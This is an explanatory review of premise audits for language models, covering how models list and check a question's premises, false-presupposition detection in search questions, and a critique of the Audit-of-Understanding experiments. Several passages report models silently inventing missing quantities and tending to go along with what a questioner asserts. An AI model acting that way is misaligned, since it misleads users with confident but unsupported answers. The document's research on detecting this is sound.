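# Auditing the premises of a question before answering it

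## What it means to audit the premises of a question

A premise audit is meant to keep a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, from basing its answers on facts it was not given. Before answering a question, the model lists the premises, which are the statements that must be true for an answer to follow. A validator, which can be the same model, another model, a logic solver or a person, then judges each premise. The model answers using only the premises that passed, and if a necessary premise did not pass, the answer must reflect that. Researchers have tried such audits on search-engine questions, arithmetic word problems and scientific claims, among other things.

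The audit is meant to catch a common failure, in which a user leaves out a rate or a quantity and the model assumes a plausible value and answers confidently. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to training. Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers to fully specified problems, and a model trained only that way gets no practice with questions that have no definite answer.

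### The pens problem

Pens cost $3 each. Maya buys some pens and a $5 notebook. How much does she spend?

An answer depends on at least four premises:

| Premise | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A pen costs $3 | given | The price is in the question |
| The notebook costs $5 | given | The price is in the question |
| Maya's total is the cost of the pens plus the cost of the notebook | inferred | It follows from her buying both |
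| Maya buys n pens, for some known n | missing | "Some" does not fix a number |

*Audit-of-Understanding* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues, 2025) classifies premises as given, inferred or missing. A given premise appears in the question or source, an inferred premise follows from what appears there, and a missing premise does neither.

"Inferred" is the hardest status to apply, because there is no sharp rule for how much an inference may rely on convention. Maya's total equals the sum of the prices only if the shop charges no sales tax and gives no discount, and the question mentions neither. A reader following the conventions of school arithmetic ignores both, but a very literal validator might not.

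A missing premise can be defined more precisely, at least in mathematics. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) defines a problem as complete when its premises leave exactly one possible value for the quantity in question. If several values fit, or none does, a premise is missing. Maya's total would be $11 with two pens, $14 with three and $17 with four, and all of these totals are consistent with the question.

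*Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) turns the idea into an automated test. A program deletes one sentence containing a digit from a problem and asks a language model whether the remainder is still solvable. If the model answers no, the program labels the deleted sentence essential; otherwise it labels the sentence redundant. If the original problem had included "Maya buys 4 pens," deleting that sentence would leave the total unknown, so it would be essential. "The shop opened in 1998" would be redundant because the total doesn't depend on it. The test is easy to run, but some labels will be wrong because they rely on a model's judgment, and the program never tests premises without digits, such as the one about adding the two costs.

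### What a model can do about the missing number

A model can respond to the pens problem in four main ways. It can make up the number of pens, say three, and reply that Maya spends $14 without stating the assumption. It can state the assumption and answer, "If she buys three pens, she spends $14." It can leave the number open and answer 3n + 5, where n is the number of pens. Or it can ask how many pens she bought.

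Tong and colleagues name these options silent hallucination, explicit assumption, conditional formulation and active elicitation. They add abstention, in which the model points out that the problem is underspecified and declines to give a definite answer. They rank asking the user highest, followed by giving the formula, abstaining, stating an assumption and silently inventing a value. The ranking is a design choice rather than a finding, and parts of it are open to dispute. A shopper who wants a rough idea of the bill may find "$14 if she buys three" more useful than a refusal. Asking the user also adds a turn to the conversation, which seems unjustified when 3n + 5 already contains everything the user needs.

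Other researchers use a different standard. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) tests a prompt that tells the model to make no unstated assumptions and to stop and output "I don't know" as soon as its reasoning depends on a missing value. On the pens problem, a model that followed this prompt would avoid answering $14, but it would also stop before reaching 3n + 5. So two studies that both report that a model "handled" missing premises well may have rewarded different behaviour.

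### Listing, checking and answering

The audit has three steps. In decomposition, the model lists the question's premises without solving anything; for the pens problem, this produces the left-hand column of the table. In validation, the validator decides whether each premise has support. Given and inferred premises both pass, so the three statuses reduce to two, supported and unsupported. In the answering step, the model uses only the premises that passed. For the pens problem, it has two prices and a rule for adding them but not the number of pens, so it can only give the formula or ask the user for the number. Audit-of-Understanding uses a separate prompt for each step.

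The audit depends on a complete list of premises. Suppose the decomposition yields the two prices and the addition rule but omits the number of pens. Every listed premise passes, yet the model can still invent that number. Even a perfect validator would not help, since it checks only the premises on the list.

Auditing premises differs from chain of thought, the widely used technique in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, because the chain-of-thought format doesn't separate what the model read from what it made up. For example, a model might write that Maya buys 3 pens, that 3 × 3 = 9, and that 9 + 5 = 14. The arithmetic is correct, but the invented number looks just like the other steps. Abdaljalil and colleagues argue that chain of thought often introduces fabricated linking facts in this way.

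A model can also make the right observation in its reasoning chain and then ignore it. For example, it notes that the number of pens is unknown, assumes three "for simplicity", and answers $14. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) scores separately whether the model detected the missing condition and whether it abstained, because a model can do well on detection and badly on abstention. An audit tries to close that gap by settling the status of each premise before any answer is written and making the answer depend on those statuses. It differs from an ordinary reasoning chain mainly in this order and constraint. When one model does all three steps, the audit is still text that the model wrote, and the model can disregard it.

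The other alternative is to let the model answer and then check the answer for mistakes in a second pass. If the second pass only redoes the arithmetic, it will miss the error in "$14". It will catch the error if it also checks where the three pens came from. Abdaljalil and colleagues object that by then the unsupported assumption may already have shaped the answer. That is plausible, but their experiments do not test it. They compared their method with chain of thought and two related techniques that draw on several reasoning paths, but not with any method that checks finished answers. They also do not discuss an advantage of late checking, which is that a finished answer shows which premises it used, whereas decomposition requires guessing them in advance.

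### Two ways for the validator to be wrong

A wrong rejection occurs when a validator rejects a premise that has support. On the pens problem, an overly literal validator might reject the addition rule because the question never excludes sales tax. The model then cannot combine the two prices, so it declines to give even the formula, though an answer was available.

A validator can also pass a premise that has no support, which is a wrong acceptance. Suppose the decomposition step produced "Maya buys 3 pens", and the validator accepted it because three is compatible with "some". The model then answers $14. This is arguably worse than giving the same answer without an audit, because the user sees a list of checked premises behind it.

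Each error has a rate:

- α is the probability that the validator rejects a premise, given that the premise has support.
- β is the probability that the validator passes a premise, given that the premise lacks support.

Neither rate means much alone. A validator that passes everything has α = 0 and β = 1, and one that rejects everything has α = 1 and β = 0. Plain accuracy can mislead too. If the fourth premise is "Maya buys 3 pens", a validator that passes everything is right about three of the four premises and scores 75%, even though it misses the only bad one.

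Abdaljalil and colleagues call a wrong rejection a false negative and a wrong acceptance a false positive, and they derive a limit on how much extra error the two rates can add to the final answers. They count "this premise has support" as the positive result. In a study that counts a detected gap as the positive result, the two terms are reversed, so readers need to compare numbers across papers carefully. Abdaljalil and colleagues also concede that a weak model may audit too strictly, which denies the user answers, or too leniently, which lets errors through.

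### Supported is not the same as true

Whether a question supports a premise is separate from whether the premise is true. In the pens problem, "A pen costs $3" passes because the price is in the question, and it would pass even if real pens cost something else. If Maya were a real person, she would have bought some definite number of pens, and the sentence giving that number would be true, but nothing in the question would support it.

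A validator checks whether a premise is supported by comparing it with a text. Checking whether the premise is true requires evidence from outside that text, such as search results, a database or an expert. Abdaljalil and colleagues check only support. They instruct the validator, "Do not introduce external knowledge", and list the lack of any outside fact-check among the method's limitations. Checking only support is mostly the right choice for a word problem, because the problem supplies its own facts and real pen prices are irrelevant.

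For some questions, a validator should not use the question itself as its source. "Who invented X?" presupposes, or takes for granted, that someone invented X. A validator that relies on the question will find this presupposition in the wording and pass it. Only a check against the world can show that nobody invented X, or that X does not exist.

The answer also depends on which text counts as the source. In an example from *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a model correctly reported that a problem lacked a price, but computed a total without comment when the question included a made-up price of $3. The model made no error if the question counts as a source, because it was answering a conditional question, but it accepted an unsupported premise if only the original problem counts. A validator's error rate therefore means little unless we know what it was supposed to check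 the premises against.

### The key assumptions check

Intelligence analysts use a similar procedure called the key assumptions check. The U.S. Army's *Intelligence Analysis* (2020), a manual for junior and mid-level analysts, defines a key assumption as a hypothesis that analysts have accepted as true and that underlies an assessment. Analysts set out their current line of thinking, write down the evidence they accept, ask why each assumption must be true and whether it holds under all conditions, and keep only the assumptions that the conclusion requires. They also rate their confidence in each assumption and ask what would undermine it. The manual recommends doing this early and in a group because "an analyst cannot effectively self-check", a concern that also applies to a model that validates its own list. Evidence that the check helps is thin. In a 2016 review for the research organisation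 RAND, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce found no agency that routinely measured whether such techniques improved its analysis. Only one of the 29 CIA assessments in one part of their sample rested on an assumptions check. It set out four assumptions, the evidence for and against each, the analysts' confidence in them, and how much the conclusion depended on each. The reviewers thought that the few documents with explicit assumption checks separated assumptions from judgments especially clearly, but they did not examine whether the conclusions were accurate. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* says that organisations rarely test structured techniques of any kind, and adopt them because they look sensible and because "something is better than nothing".

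## Checking the presuppositions of search-engine questions

In January 2021, Google answered the question "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" with "Thomas Edison". Edison was not a linguist, and the reply lets the user go on believing that a linguist invented it. *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (Kim, Pavlick and colleagues, 2021) proposed a three-stage system to catch such errors. It extracts a question's presuppositions from its wording, checks each one against a source, and tells the user which one failed. This amounts to a premise audit, built from a grammar parser, sentence templates and small classifiers before chatbots came into wide use.

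### How common the problem is

Kim and colleagues studied Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, each paired with a Wikipedia page. In this collection, 51% of the questions count as unanswerable. Two of the researchers read 100 unanswerable wh-questions (who, what, when and so on) and agreed that 30 of them presupposed something the page did not support. For example, one user searched for the stock symbol of Mars candy, but Mars is not publicly traded and has no symbol. Other questions, such as "what kind of vw jetta do i have", were unanswerable for unrelated reasons.

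Wh-questions make up about 69% of the collection, so the researchers estimated that unverifiable presuppositions explain about 21% of unanswerable questions (0.30 × 0.69). The estimate is rough because it rests on 100 questions and moderate agreement between two readers, and it assumes no such failures among other kinds of question. The figure has also changed meaning in later citations. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) gives it as the share of natural questions with false presuppositions. The share of all questions in the collection would be nearer 11%, since only half of them are unanswerable.

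An unverifiable presupposition can be true but not mentioned on the page. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) counted only presuppositions that are false given general world knowledge. It found them in fewer than 5% of the Natural Questions searches, but in 25% of the questions on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from chatbot logs by hand and found them in about 13%.

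### Extracting presuppositions from the wording

Negating a sentence doesn't change what it presupposes. Both "I like my sister" and "I don't like my sister" take for granted that the speaker has a sister. Some words and constructions, which linguists call triggers, signal presuppositions regularly enough for a program to find them. Kim and colleagues used six kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | Search | Presupposition |
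|---|---|---|
| Question word | which philosopher advocated the idea of return to nature | Some philosopher advocated it |
| "The" | when is the year of the cat in chinese zodiac | There is a year of the cat, and only one |
| Possessive | what do the colors on ecuador's flag mean | Ecuador has a flag |
| Verb such as "discover" | when was it discovered that the sun rotates | The sun rotates |
| Time clause | how old was macbeth when he died in the play | Macbeth died in the play |
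| "If" with a past tense | who would have been president if the south won the civil war | The South did not win |

A parser works out the question's grammatical structure, and a template turns each trigger into a statement. In the lightbulb question, "which linguist" becomes "some linguist invented the lightbulb", and "the lightbulb" becomes a statement that the lightbulb exists.

One of the researchers checked 162 presuppositions that the program generated from 53 questions and judged 134 (82.7%) valid. Another 18 were ungrammatical. The remaining ten were grammatical, but the questions did not presuppose them. The templates don't account for meaning, so "Bachelor's degree" produced the statement that "Bachelor" has a "degree".

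### Checking each presupposition against a page

For the second stage, Kim and colleagues mainly used entailment models, classifiers that predict whether one text supports another. A Wikipedia page is often too long for such a model, so they compared the presupposition with each sentence separately. The presupposition passed if at least one sentence supported it. A page about the lightbulb presumably has no sentence implying that a linguist invented it, so that presupposition would fail. The method is poorly suited to claims of uniqueness, because a single sentence rarely shows that there is only one of something.

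To test this stage on its own, Kim and colleagues corrected the generated presuppositions by hand and labelled 462 of them as verifiable or not from the page. Their best model was right 79% of the time, compared with 78% for always guessing the more common label. It improved more on macro F1, which gives both labels equal weight, scoring 0.60 against 0.44 for the constant guess. So the model correctly labelled some of the rarer cases but made almost as many new mistakes on the more common ones. They do not report wrong rejections and wrong acceptances separately, so α and β are unknown.

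### Explaining the failure

The last stage inserts the failed presupposition into a template. The reply to the lightbulb question is that it is unanswerable because there is insufficient evidence that any linguist invented the lightbulb. Kim and colleagues chose "could not verify" or "unclear" over "false" because a claim can be true even if one page doesn't mention it.

They also asked whether people want such explanations. Five raters compared four kinds of reply to 100 questions with failed presuppositions: a bare statement that the question was unanswerable, an explanation that named the failed presupposition, a random sentence from a related article given as the reason, and the output of a system that searched all of Wikipedia. The random sentence tested whether raters simply liked longer replies. Raters preferred the presupposition explanations to each alternative, most clearly to the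 bare statement. But the researchers had polished these explanations by hand and had already confirmed that each presupposition failed, so the study shows that people would like the output of a pipeline that made no mistakes.

The real pipeline helped much less. Kim and colleagues gave its presuppositions and verdicts to a question-answering model as extra input. The model's accuracy at telling answerable from unanswerable questions rose from 69.5% to 70.3%, and its average F1 on the answers rose from 0.645 to 0.649. The model changed its judgments about answerability more often than these small net gains suggest. It correctly switched to "unanswerable" on 11.9% of the unanswerable questions, but wrong switches ran at about 9% in each direction.

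In one search, a user asked who played David Brent's girlfriend in *The Office*. The original model named Julia Davis, who had voiced a different character. With the presupposition "David Brent has a girlfriend" added to its input, the model correctly changed its answer to "unanswerable". In another search, a user asked what Loihi, an undersea volcano, is and where it originates from. The original model correctly answered the Hawaii hotspot. The validator then wrongly rejected the presupposition "there is some place that it originates from", possibly because its input contained only that statement, which doesn't specify what "it" is, and the model withdrew its correct answer.

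### When the false presupposition is not on the list

Suppose that the first stage had turned the lightbulb question into a slightly different list:

- The lightbulb exists.
- Someone invented the lightbulb.

Both statements are true, so both would pass, and the system would answer "Thomas Edison", just as Google did. As in the pens problem, the validator cannot catch what is missing from the list. The answering model is also unlikely to notice the problem by itself, because language models tend to go along with what a questioner asserts.

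Templates will miss some presuppositions, because many have no trigger. One Reddit user in Yu and colleagues' data asked how anything can happen if every action has an equal and opposite reaction. The question falsely presupposes that both forces act on the same object, but no word or construction in it signals this. Yu and colleagues sorted 50 false presuppositions by type and found that 22% involved a mistaken relationship between facts, as this one does, and another 22% a mistaken property. They describe both types as often very implicit.

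Language models list a question's presuppositions better than templates do. In *PreWoMe*, Han, Park and Lee (2023) showed GPT-4 a few examples and asked it to list the presuppositions of each new question. Of the 395 presuppositions they checked by hand, 391 were valid. This check measured only whether the listed presuppositions were valid, not whether any were missing, so it does not show that extraction is solved. The two-line lightbulb list above would score 100%. In the same study, GPT-4 recognised 74.4% of the questions with false presuppositions, but the published results do not show how many of the misses came from incomplete lists and how many from wrong verdicts.

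Even so, listing assumptions seems worthwhile. In *Identifying and Answering Questions with False Assumptions*, Wang and Blanco (2025) tested five language models and found that generating and checking individual assumptions brought further gains beyond those from retrieved evidence.

### Turning the question into a logical form

*Don't Let It Hallucinate* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the templates with a logical expression. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, rewrites the question as a relation between named things. The question of whether *The Return of the King* was nominated for Best Director becomes Nominated("The Return of the King", "Academy Award for Best Director"), and the lightbulb question would become something like Invented(linguist, lightbulb). Two annotators checked 200 of these expressions and found that all matched their questions.

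A retriever then searches a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, for the facts closest to the expression. GPT-4o-mini compares the expression with the retrieved facts and decides whether the question contains a false premise. If it does, the program adds the note "This question contains a false premise" to the question before passing it to the answering model. Unlike Kim and colleagues' explanation, the note doesn't identify the false premise.

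The main test used questions generated from a knowledge graph, such as whether Hercules is a cast member of *The Return of the King*. This is not really a false-premise question, because someone who asks it is not assuming that Hercules is in the cast. In this test, a "false premise" means only that the correct answer is "no", so the note nearly gives away the answer. The results are better evidence about fact-checking than about presuppositions.

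With those limits, the detector worked well on GPT-4o-mini. The model flagged 44.4% of the false-premise questions when asked directly, 88.9% with the best retriever, and 94.4% with logical forms for both retrieval and judgment. With logical forms, the share of true-premise questions wrongly flagged fell from 13.3% to about 1%. On FEVER, a set of claims to be checked against Wikipedia text, the detector with a simpler retriever wrongly flagged 38.8% of true claims without logical forms and 16.3% with them.

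The method did worse under other conditions. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, did the checking with the same retriever and logical forms, it wrongly flagged 60% of the true-premise questions. GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged 53.3% of the true-premise questions after the researchers rewrote the questions to be longer and more natural. Overall accuracy on the longer questions was still 90.5%, but only because most of them had false premises. Most real questions have true premises, and Wang and colleagues found that methods that catch more false presuppositions tend to do worse on ordinary questions.

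Qin and colleagues then compared the final answers produced by the plain question, a blanket warning that any question might contain a false premise, and their own method, which adds its note only to flagged questions.

| Answering model | Plain question | Blanket warning | Note after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.8% | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 94.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% | 86.7% | 89.5% |
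| Mistral-7B | 87.6% | 86.7% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.4% | 86.7% | 95.2% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 89.5% | 90.5% | 91.4% |

On GPT-4o-mini, a one-sentence warning did as well as the full method of logic and retrieval. The checking helped most on Qwen2.5-7B, where the blanket warning made results worse. Most of the other differences are small and may rest on very few questions. Every accuracy in the table is a whole multiple of 1/105, which suggests a test of 105 questions, but a separate breakdown lists 427 answers that the method newly got right on GPT-4o-mini.

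In one of the published examples, the system also reached a verdict that its evidence did not support. The question was whether *The Dark Knight* received an award at the 16th Screen Actors Guild Awards. The system retrieved the fact that the film had received one at the 81st Academy Awards, and flagged the premise as false. But a film can win both, so this fact does not contradict the premise. The answering model changed its "yes" to "no", which was correct, but the same reasoning would reject an award the film had won if the retriever missed it.

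### Checking questions that have presuppositions of their own

Many claim checkers turn each part of a claim into a question and look for the answer. Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025), in *If We May De-Presuppose*, point out that the question can assume what it should test. Their example is the claim that a Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928. A model might turn this into "Which Bollywood movie has won the Oscar in 1928?", which presupposes that a Bollywood movie won and that there was an Oscar that year, although the first Oscars were awarded in 1929.

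Their remedy is an extra rewriting step. A language model first breaks the claim into questions, and a second prompt splits each question until, ideally, no presuppositions remain. The Oscar question becomes three: whether there was an Oscar in 1928; if so, whether any Bollywood movie won it; and if one did, which. A reasoning model then reads all the questions and the evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim. Split the same way, the lightbulb question would start with whether any linguist invented the lightbulb, which would expose the false presupposition.

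Roy Dipta and Ferraro tested this on biomedical claims (BioNLI) and claims from Wikipedia (WiCE), using three wordings of the final prompt and the reasoning models QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B and o4-mini. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims. Most of the benefit came from breaking the claim into questions. With QwQ-32B and one of the prompts, accuracy on the full biomedical set rose from 72.3% to 76.7% with ordinary questions, and to 77.7% after the rewriting. With the same model and prompt on WiCE, accuracy rose from 73.4% to 78.2% with ordinary questions but fell to 76.4% after the rewriting.

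Removing presuppositions had mixed results in Roy Dipta and Ferraro's full data, although they write that it helps in all settings. Compared with ordinary questions, the rewritten ones never lowered accuracy on the biomedical claims, but they did in four of six comparisons on WiCE. The largest gain was 3.5 points, for o4-mini on a sample of 300 biomedical claims. Wrong acceptances of unsupported claims fell from 43% to 35% in that sample, while wrong rejections of supported claims rose only from 14.3% to 15%. Neither step helped on FEVER, probably because its claims average eight words and there was little to break up.

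They also measured omissions, which neither Kim and colleagues nor Han and colleagues did. WiCE lists the sub-claims in each claim, and a language model judged whether the generated questions covered them. Questions from o4-mini covered 89.2% of the sub-claims and those from QwQ-32B covered 87.4%, so both sets missed more than a tenth. Coverage of unstated presuppositions could well be lower, because sub-claims are stated in the text.

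The researchers also did not check by hand whether the rewritten questions were free of presuppositions, and one of their examples shows that some were not. For a claim about hormone levels in a genetic disease (DM), the rewriting turned five questions into twenty. The new list included "Does DM exist?" but kept "What causes the ACTH hypersecretion in DM?", which presupposes that patients with DM secrete too much ACTH. The reasoning model skipped about half of the twenty questions and rejected the claim, which the dataset labels as supported.

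## Audit-of-Understanding, which lists, checks and then solves

The reasoning model in the last example skipped about half of its questions and still gave a verdict. Audit-of-Understanding, which Abdaljalil and colleagues published in October 2025, is meant to prevent this by making the model label every premise on its list before it answers. The same model writes the list, judges it and solves the problem, without a parser, search engine or extra training.

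### The three prompts

In the first prompt, the model must list the minimal premises that an answer needs, without solving the problem. The ban on solving makes sense because a model that had already settled on $14 for the pens problem might work backwards and list "Maya buys 3 pens" as a premise. Asking for minimal premises keeps out statements such as "the shop is open", but it probably also makes omissions more likely. For example, a model might leave out the rule for adding the two costs because it seems too obvious. A good list for the pens problem contains the same four premises as before.

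In the second prompt, the model labels each premise SUPPORTED or MISSING and gives a reason, without using outside knowledge. It should label the two prices and the addition rule SUPPORTED and the number of pens MISSING. The reasons make the audit easier for a person to check. If the model labelled "Maya buys 3 pens" SUPPORTED, it would have to cite something in the question, and a reader could see that the number three isn't there.

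In the third prompt, the model solves the problem and cites only supported premises. If it needs a premise that is missing, it must answer conditionally. For the pens problem, it could answer 3n + 5 and cite the two prices and the addition rule. "If she buys three pens, she spends $14" also seems to satisfy the instruction. The prompt therefore allows both giving a formula and stating an assumption, which Tong and colleagues rank differently.

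Only the wording of the third prompt requires the model to follow its own labels. The citations help a little, since a program could check whether an answer cites a premise labelled MISSING. But a model that makes up the number of pens will probably write 3 × 3 = 9 without citing that number as a premise, so the check would find nothing wrong.

### Three tags in the theory, two labels in the prompts

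In their formal description, Abdaljalil and colleagues tag each premise as given, inferred or missing, but their printed prompts have only two labels, so given and inferred premises share one.

| Premise | Tag in the formal description | Label in the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A pen costs $3 | given | SUPPORTED |
| The notebook costs $5 | given | SUPPORTED |
| Maya's total is the cost of the pens plus the cost of the notebook | inferred | SUPPORTED |
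| Maya buys n pens, for some known n | missing | MISSING |

The solving step doesn't need to distinguish given premises from inferred ones, but someone reviewing the audit might. The validator can confirm a given premise by finding it in the question, but for an inferred premise it has to judge whether the inference is allowed, which can depend on conventions such as ignoring sales tax. Mistakes are probably more common among inferred premises, but a reviewer can't tell from the label which supported premises are inferred and should be checked first. Researchers also can't use the labels to tell whether a validator's wrong rejections (α) are concentrated among inferred premises.

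Audit-of-Understanding has no label for a premise that the question contradicts, such as "A pen costs $4". A validator would presumably choose MISSING, which keeps the premise out of the answer but doesn't show that the model misread the price.

The theory and the prompts also treat missing premises differently. In the theory, the system averages over the possibilities for an unvalidated premise, weighting each by its probability. For the pens problem, this would require a probability for one pen, for two pens and so on. The third prompt replaces the averaging with a conditional answer, which is arguably better for the user because nobody has good probabilities for how many pens Maya buys.

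### The experiments

Abdaljalil and colleagues tested the prompts on three sets of school mathematics problems. GSM8K has grade-school word problems, MultiArith has multi-step arithmetic word problems, and SVAMP has fourth-grade problems that take at most two steps. They used three small open models from 2023 and 2024, Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-7B and Phi-3.5 Mini, without further training.

Each model could write at most 526 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At 1.0, the model draws tokens according to its own probabilities, so a second run can give a different answer. The researchers ran each input once.

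Audit-of-Understanding compares the audit with three other methods. The first is chain of thought, which the paper calls "greedy". Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token, which doesn't fit a fixed temperature of 1.0, so it is unclear which setting this baseline used. The second is self-consistency, in which the model writes 20 separate chains of thought and the most common final answer is used.

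The third was CoT-Decoding, which Wang and Zhou (2024) introduced in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*. The program starts one answer from each of the ten most likely first tokens and continues each greedily, without instructing the model to reason. It then keeps the answer in which the model was most confident, measured by the gap in probability between the best and second-best token at each position in the final answer. In one of their examples, a customer buys 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. Google's PaLM-2 Large immediately answered $60, with a gap of 0.03. From one of the alternative first tokens, it worked through the sum and reached the correct $64, with a gap of 0.99.

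Abdaljalil and colleagues report these accuracies for the audit:

| Model | GSM8K | MultiArith | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 64% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 90% | 52% | 68% |

They write that the audit matched or beat the best baseline for every model and dataset. The gains on Phi-3.5 Mini were marginal, which they attribute to the model already doing well without the audit.

### Most of the largest gain comes from a weak baseline

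The paper's abstract gives gains of up to 30 points on GSM8K, up to 45 on MultiArith and 20 to 28 on SVAMP over the three baselines. For Mistral, the audit's gains over greedy chain of thought were much smaller, between 4 and 8 points. The 45-point gain is also a Mistral result, but it is over self-consistency on MultiArith. The audit scored 64% there, so self-consistency must have scored about 19%, while greedy chain of thought scored between 56% and 60%.

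It would be very unusual for voting to do that much harm. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which introduced the technique, found that it improved arithmetic on all four models tested. On MultiArith itself, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) reports that Google's PaLM 540B scored 66.1% with a single chain of thought and 89.0% with a vote among 40. Voting should help even more at a temperature of 1.0, because it averages out the random slips that a high temperature causes.

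One possible explanation is that the sampled answers contained little reasoning to vote on. Wang and Zhou tested Mistral-7B without instruction tuning on GSM8K. With a chain-of-thought prompt, it scored 17.5% on a single attempt and 39.4% with a vote among ten. Without the prompt, voting reached only 12.9%, because the model tended to answer immediately. Voting without the prompt therefore did worse than a single attempt with it, as in the audit experiments.

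The same research group had found a similar result a few months earlier in *Theorem-of-Thought* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues, 2025). They tested a different reasoning method on the same three models against the same three baselines, and self-consistency with Mistral scored 21% on what they call MultiArith. They gave every method the question in a bare question-and-answer format. If they reused this setup for the audit, the prompts for the sampled answers may have lacked a chain-of-thought instruction, but this is a guess.

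The comparison with greedy chain of thought is more informative, but that baseline also looks low. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) ran 14 models on 20 datasets, including a Mistral 7B on GSM8K. *Not All Votes Count!* (2024) reports results for a Mistral 7B with several prompting methods, including one that has the model plan before solving the problem.

| Study | Method, with a Mistral 7B model | Accuracy on GSM8K |
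|---|---|---|
| Abdaljalil and colleagues | Greedy chain of thought | 40–44% |
| Abdaljalil and colleagues | Audit-of-Understanding | 48% |
| Sprague and colleagues | Chain of thought | 56.2% |
| *Not All Votes Count!* | Plan, then solve | 58.1% |
| *Not All Votes Count!* | Chain of thought | 58.8% |
| *Not All Votes Count!* | Vote among 16 chains of thought | 75.7% |

Mistral did worse with the audit than it did elsewhere with ordinary chain of thought. The audit may not be the cause, because the studies used different prompts and settings, and possibly different versions of Mistral. Sprague and colleagues decoded greedily, for example, and a small model usually does somewhat worse at arithmetic when it samples at a temperature of 1.0. A gain of 4 to 8 points within one study may still be real. But the audit might be recovering accuracy lost because of the settings, in which case the gain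 could shrink or vanish under better settings.

The audit's one clear advantage over voting is that it takes less computation, with three prompts instead of the 20 complete solutions that self-consistency needs. That would be a good reason to use it if it were as accurate as a properly working vote, but on the published GSM8K figures it is far less accurate.

### DeepSeek's 90% on GSM8K

The 90% for DeepSeek-7B is the highest figure in the results and the hardest to believe. The paper's footnote links to DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model, which had extra instruction training. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), a paper by the company's researchers, lists DeepSeek Chat 7B at 62.6% on GSM8K with no worked examples in the prompt. The researchers trained that chat model for their own comparison, so it may differ slightly from the public one. Even so, the 27-point gap is far larger than any gain the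 audit achieved over chain of thought on Mistral.

The researchers may have run a different model. They link to the older chat model but cite the report on DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger family of reasoning models from 2025. A small model from that family could plausibly reach 90%.

But then DeepSeek-7B should have done well on MultiArith, and it scored only 52%. MultiArith is usually easier than GSM8K. According to *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Math Reasoning Tasks* (2024), nearly all the methods and models tested solved over 90% of MultiArith when allowed three attempts. With self-consistency, Meta's Llama 3-8B scored 100% on MultiArith and 31% on GSM8K. In the audit experiments, DeepSeek-7B scored higher on GSM8K than on MultiArith.

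A mix-up between datasets could explain part of this. In *Theorem-of-Thought*, the group breaks its MultiArith results down by "depth" and "length", but MultiArith has no such levels. They belong to a similarly named test, the multi-step arithmetic task in the BIG-Bench Hard collection, for which Wang and Zhou generated problems at those levels. Those problems are bare calculations with no story. On the easiest level, Mistral scored 57% with greedy chain of thought and 21% with self-consistency in *Theorem-of-Thought*. The corresponding MultiArith scores in the audit experiments are similar, at 56–60% and about 19%.

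The close match suggests that the group used the same problems again, though both papers describe MultiArith as word problems. If so, the 45-point gain comes from a task on which a premise audit has almost nothing to check, because a calculation such as 4 × (7 − 2) + 9 cannot leave out a needed quantity, such as the number of pens. But the audit's 64% would also be plausible for Mistral on the real MultiArith, where Wang and Zhou got 66.5% from an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B with CoT-Decoding. The released code could show which problems the group used and which DeepSeek model it ran.

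### Complete problems give the audit little to do

Every problem in the three benchmarks contains everything needed to solve it, so the right label for a necessary premise is nearly always SUPPORTED. A validator that passed every premise would therefore look almost perfect. Its β would be 1, but this would harm the answers only when the first prompt had produced a bad premise.

That does happen, so the audit can still help on complete problems. Suppose the pens problem said that Maya buys 4 pens, but the model listed "Maya buys 5 pens". A careful validator would compare the premise with the question and reject it. Abdaljalil and colleagues are mainly concerned with invented linking facts, which can also turn up in a complete problem, but they don't report how often the second prompt caught either kind of mistake.

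Wrong rejections lower scores on these benchmarks more than wrong acceptances do. If the validator rejected "Maya buys 4 pens", the model would answer 3n + 5, and a scorer looking for 17 would presumably mark it wrong. Scores mostly don't reflect excessive leniency, although that is the more worrying fault in a method meant to stop models from making things up. Abdaljalil and colleagues write that the audit helps stronger models to avoid hallucinations "particularly on underdetermined or adversarially structured problems", but their experiments contain no set of underdetermined problems.

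Researchers could set up such a test without much difficulty by running the three prompts on complete problems and on incomplete versions produced by the deletion method from *Pause or Fabricate?*. Any premises rejected in the complete version would be wrong rejections, and a definite answer to the incomplete version would show that an unsupported value had got through, either because the validator passed it or because the model used it anyway. Comparing the labels with the answers would separate these two causes.

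Abdaljalil and colleagues also ran no ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see whether it matters. The three prompts make the model read the problem repeatedly, write more, and organise the facts before it calculates. Any of these could raise accuracy even if the labels in the second step were useless. An obvious test of the checking step would be to keep the first and third prompts, mark every premise SUPPORTED automatically, and see whether accuracy falls.

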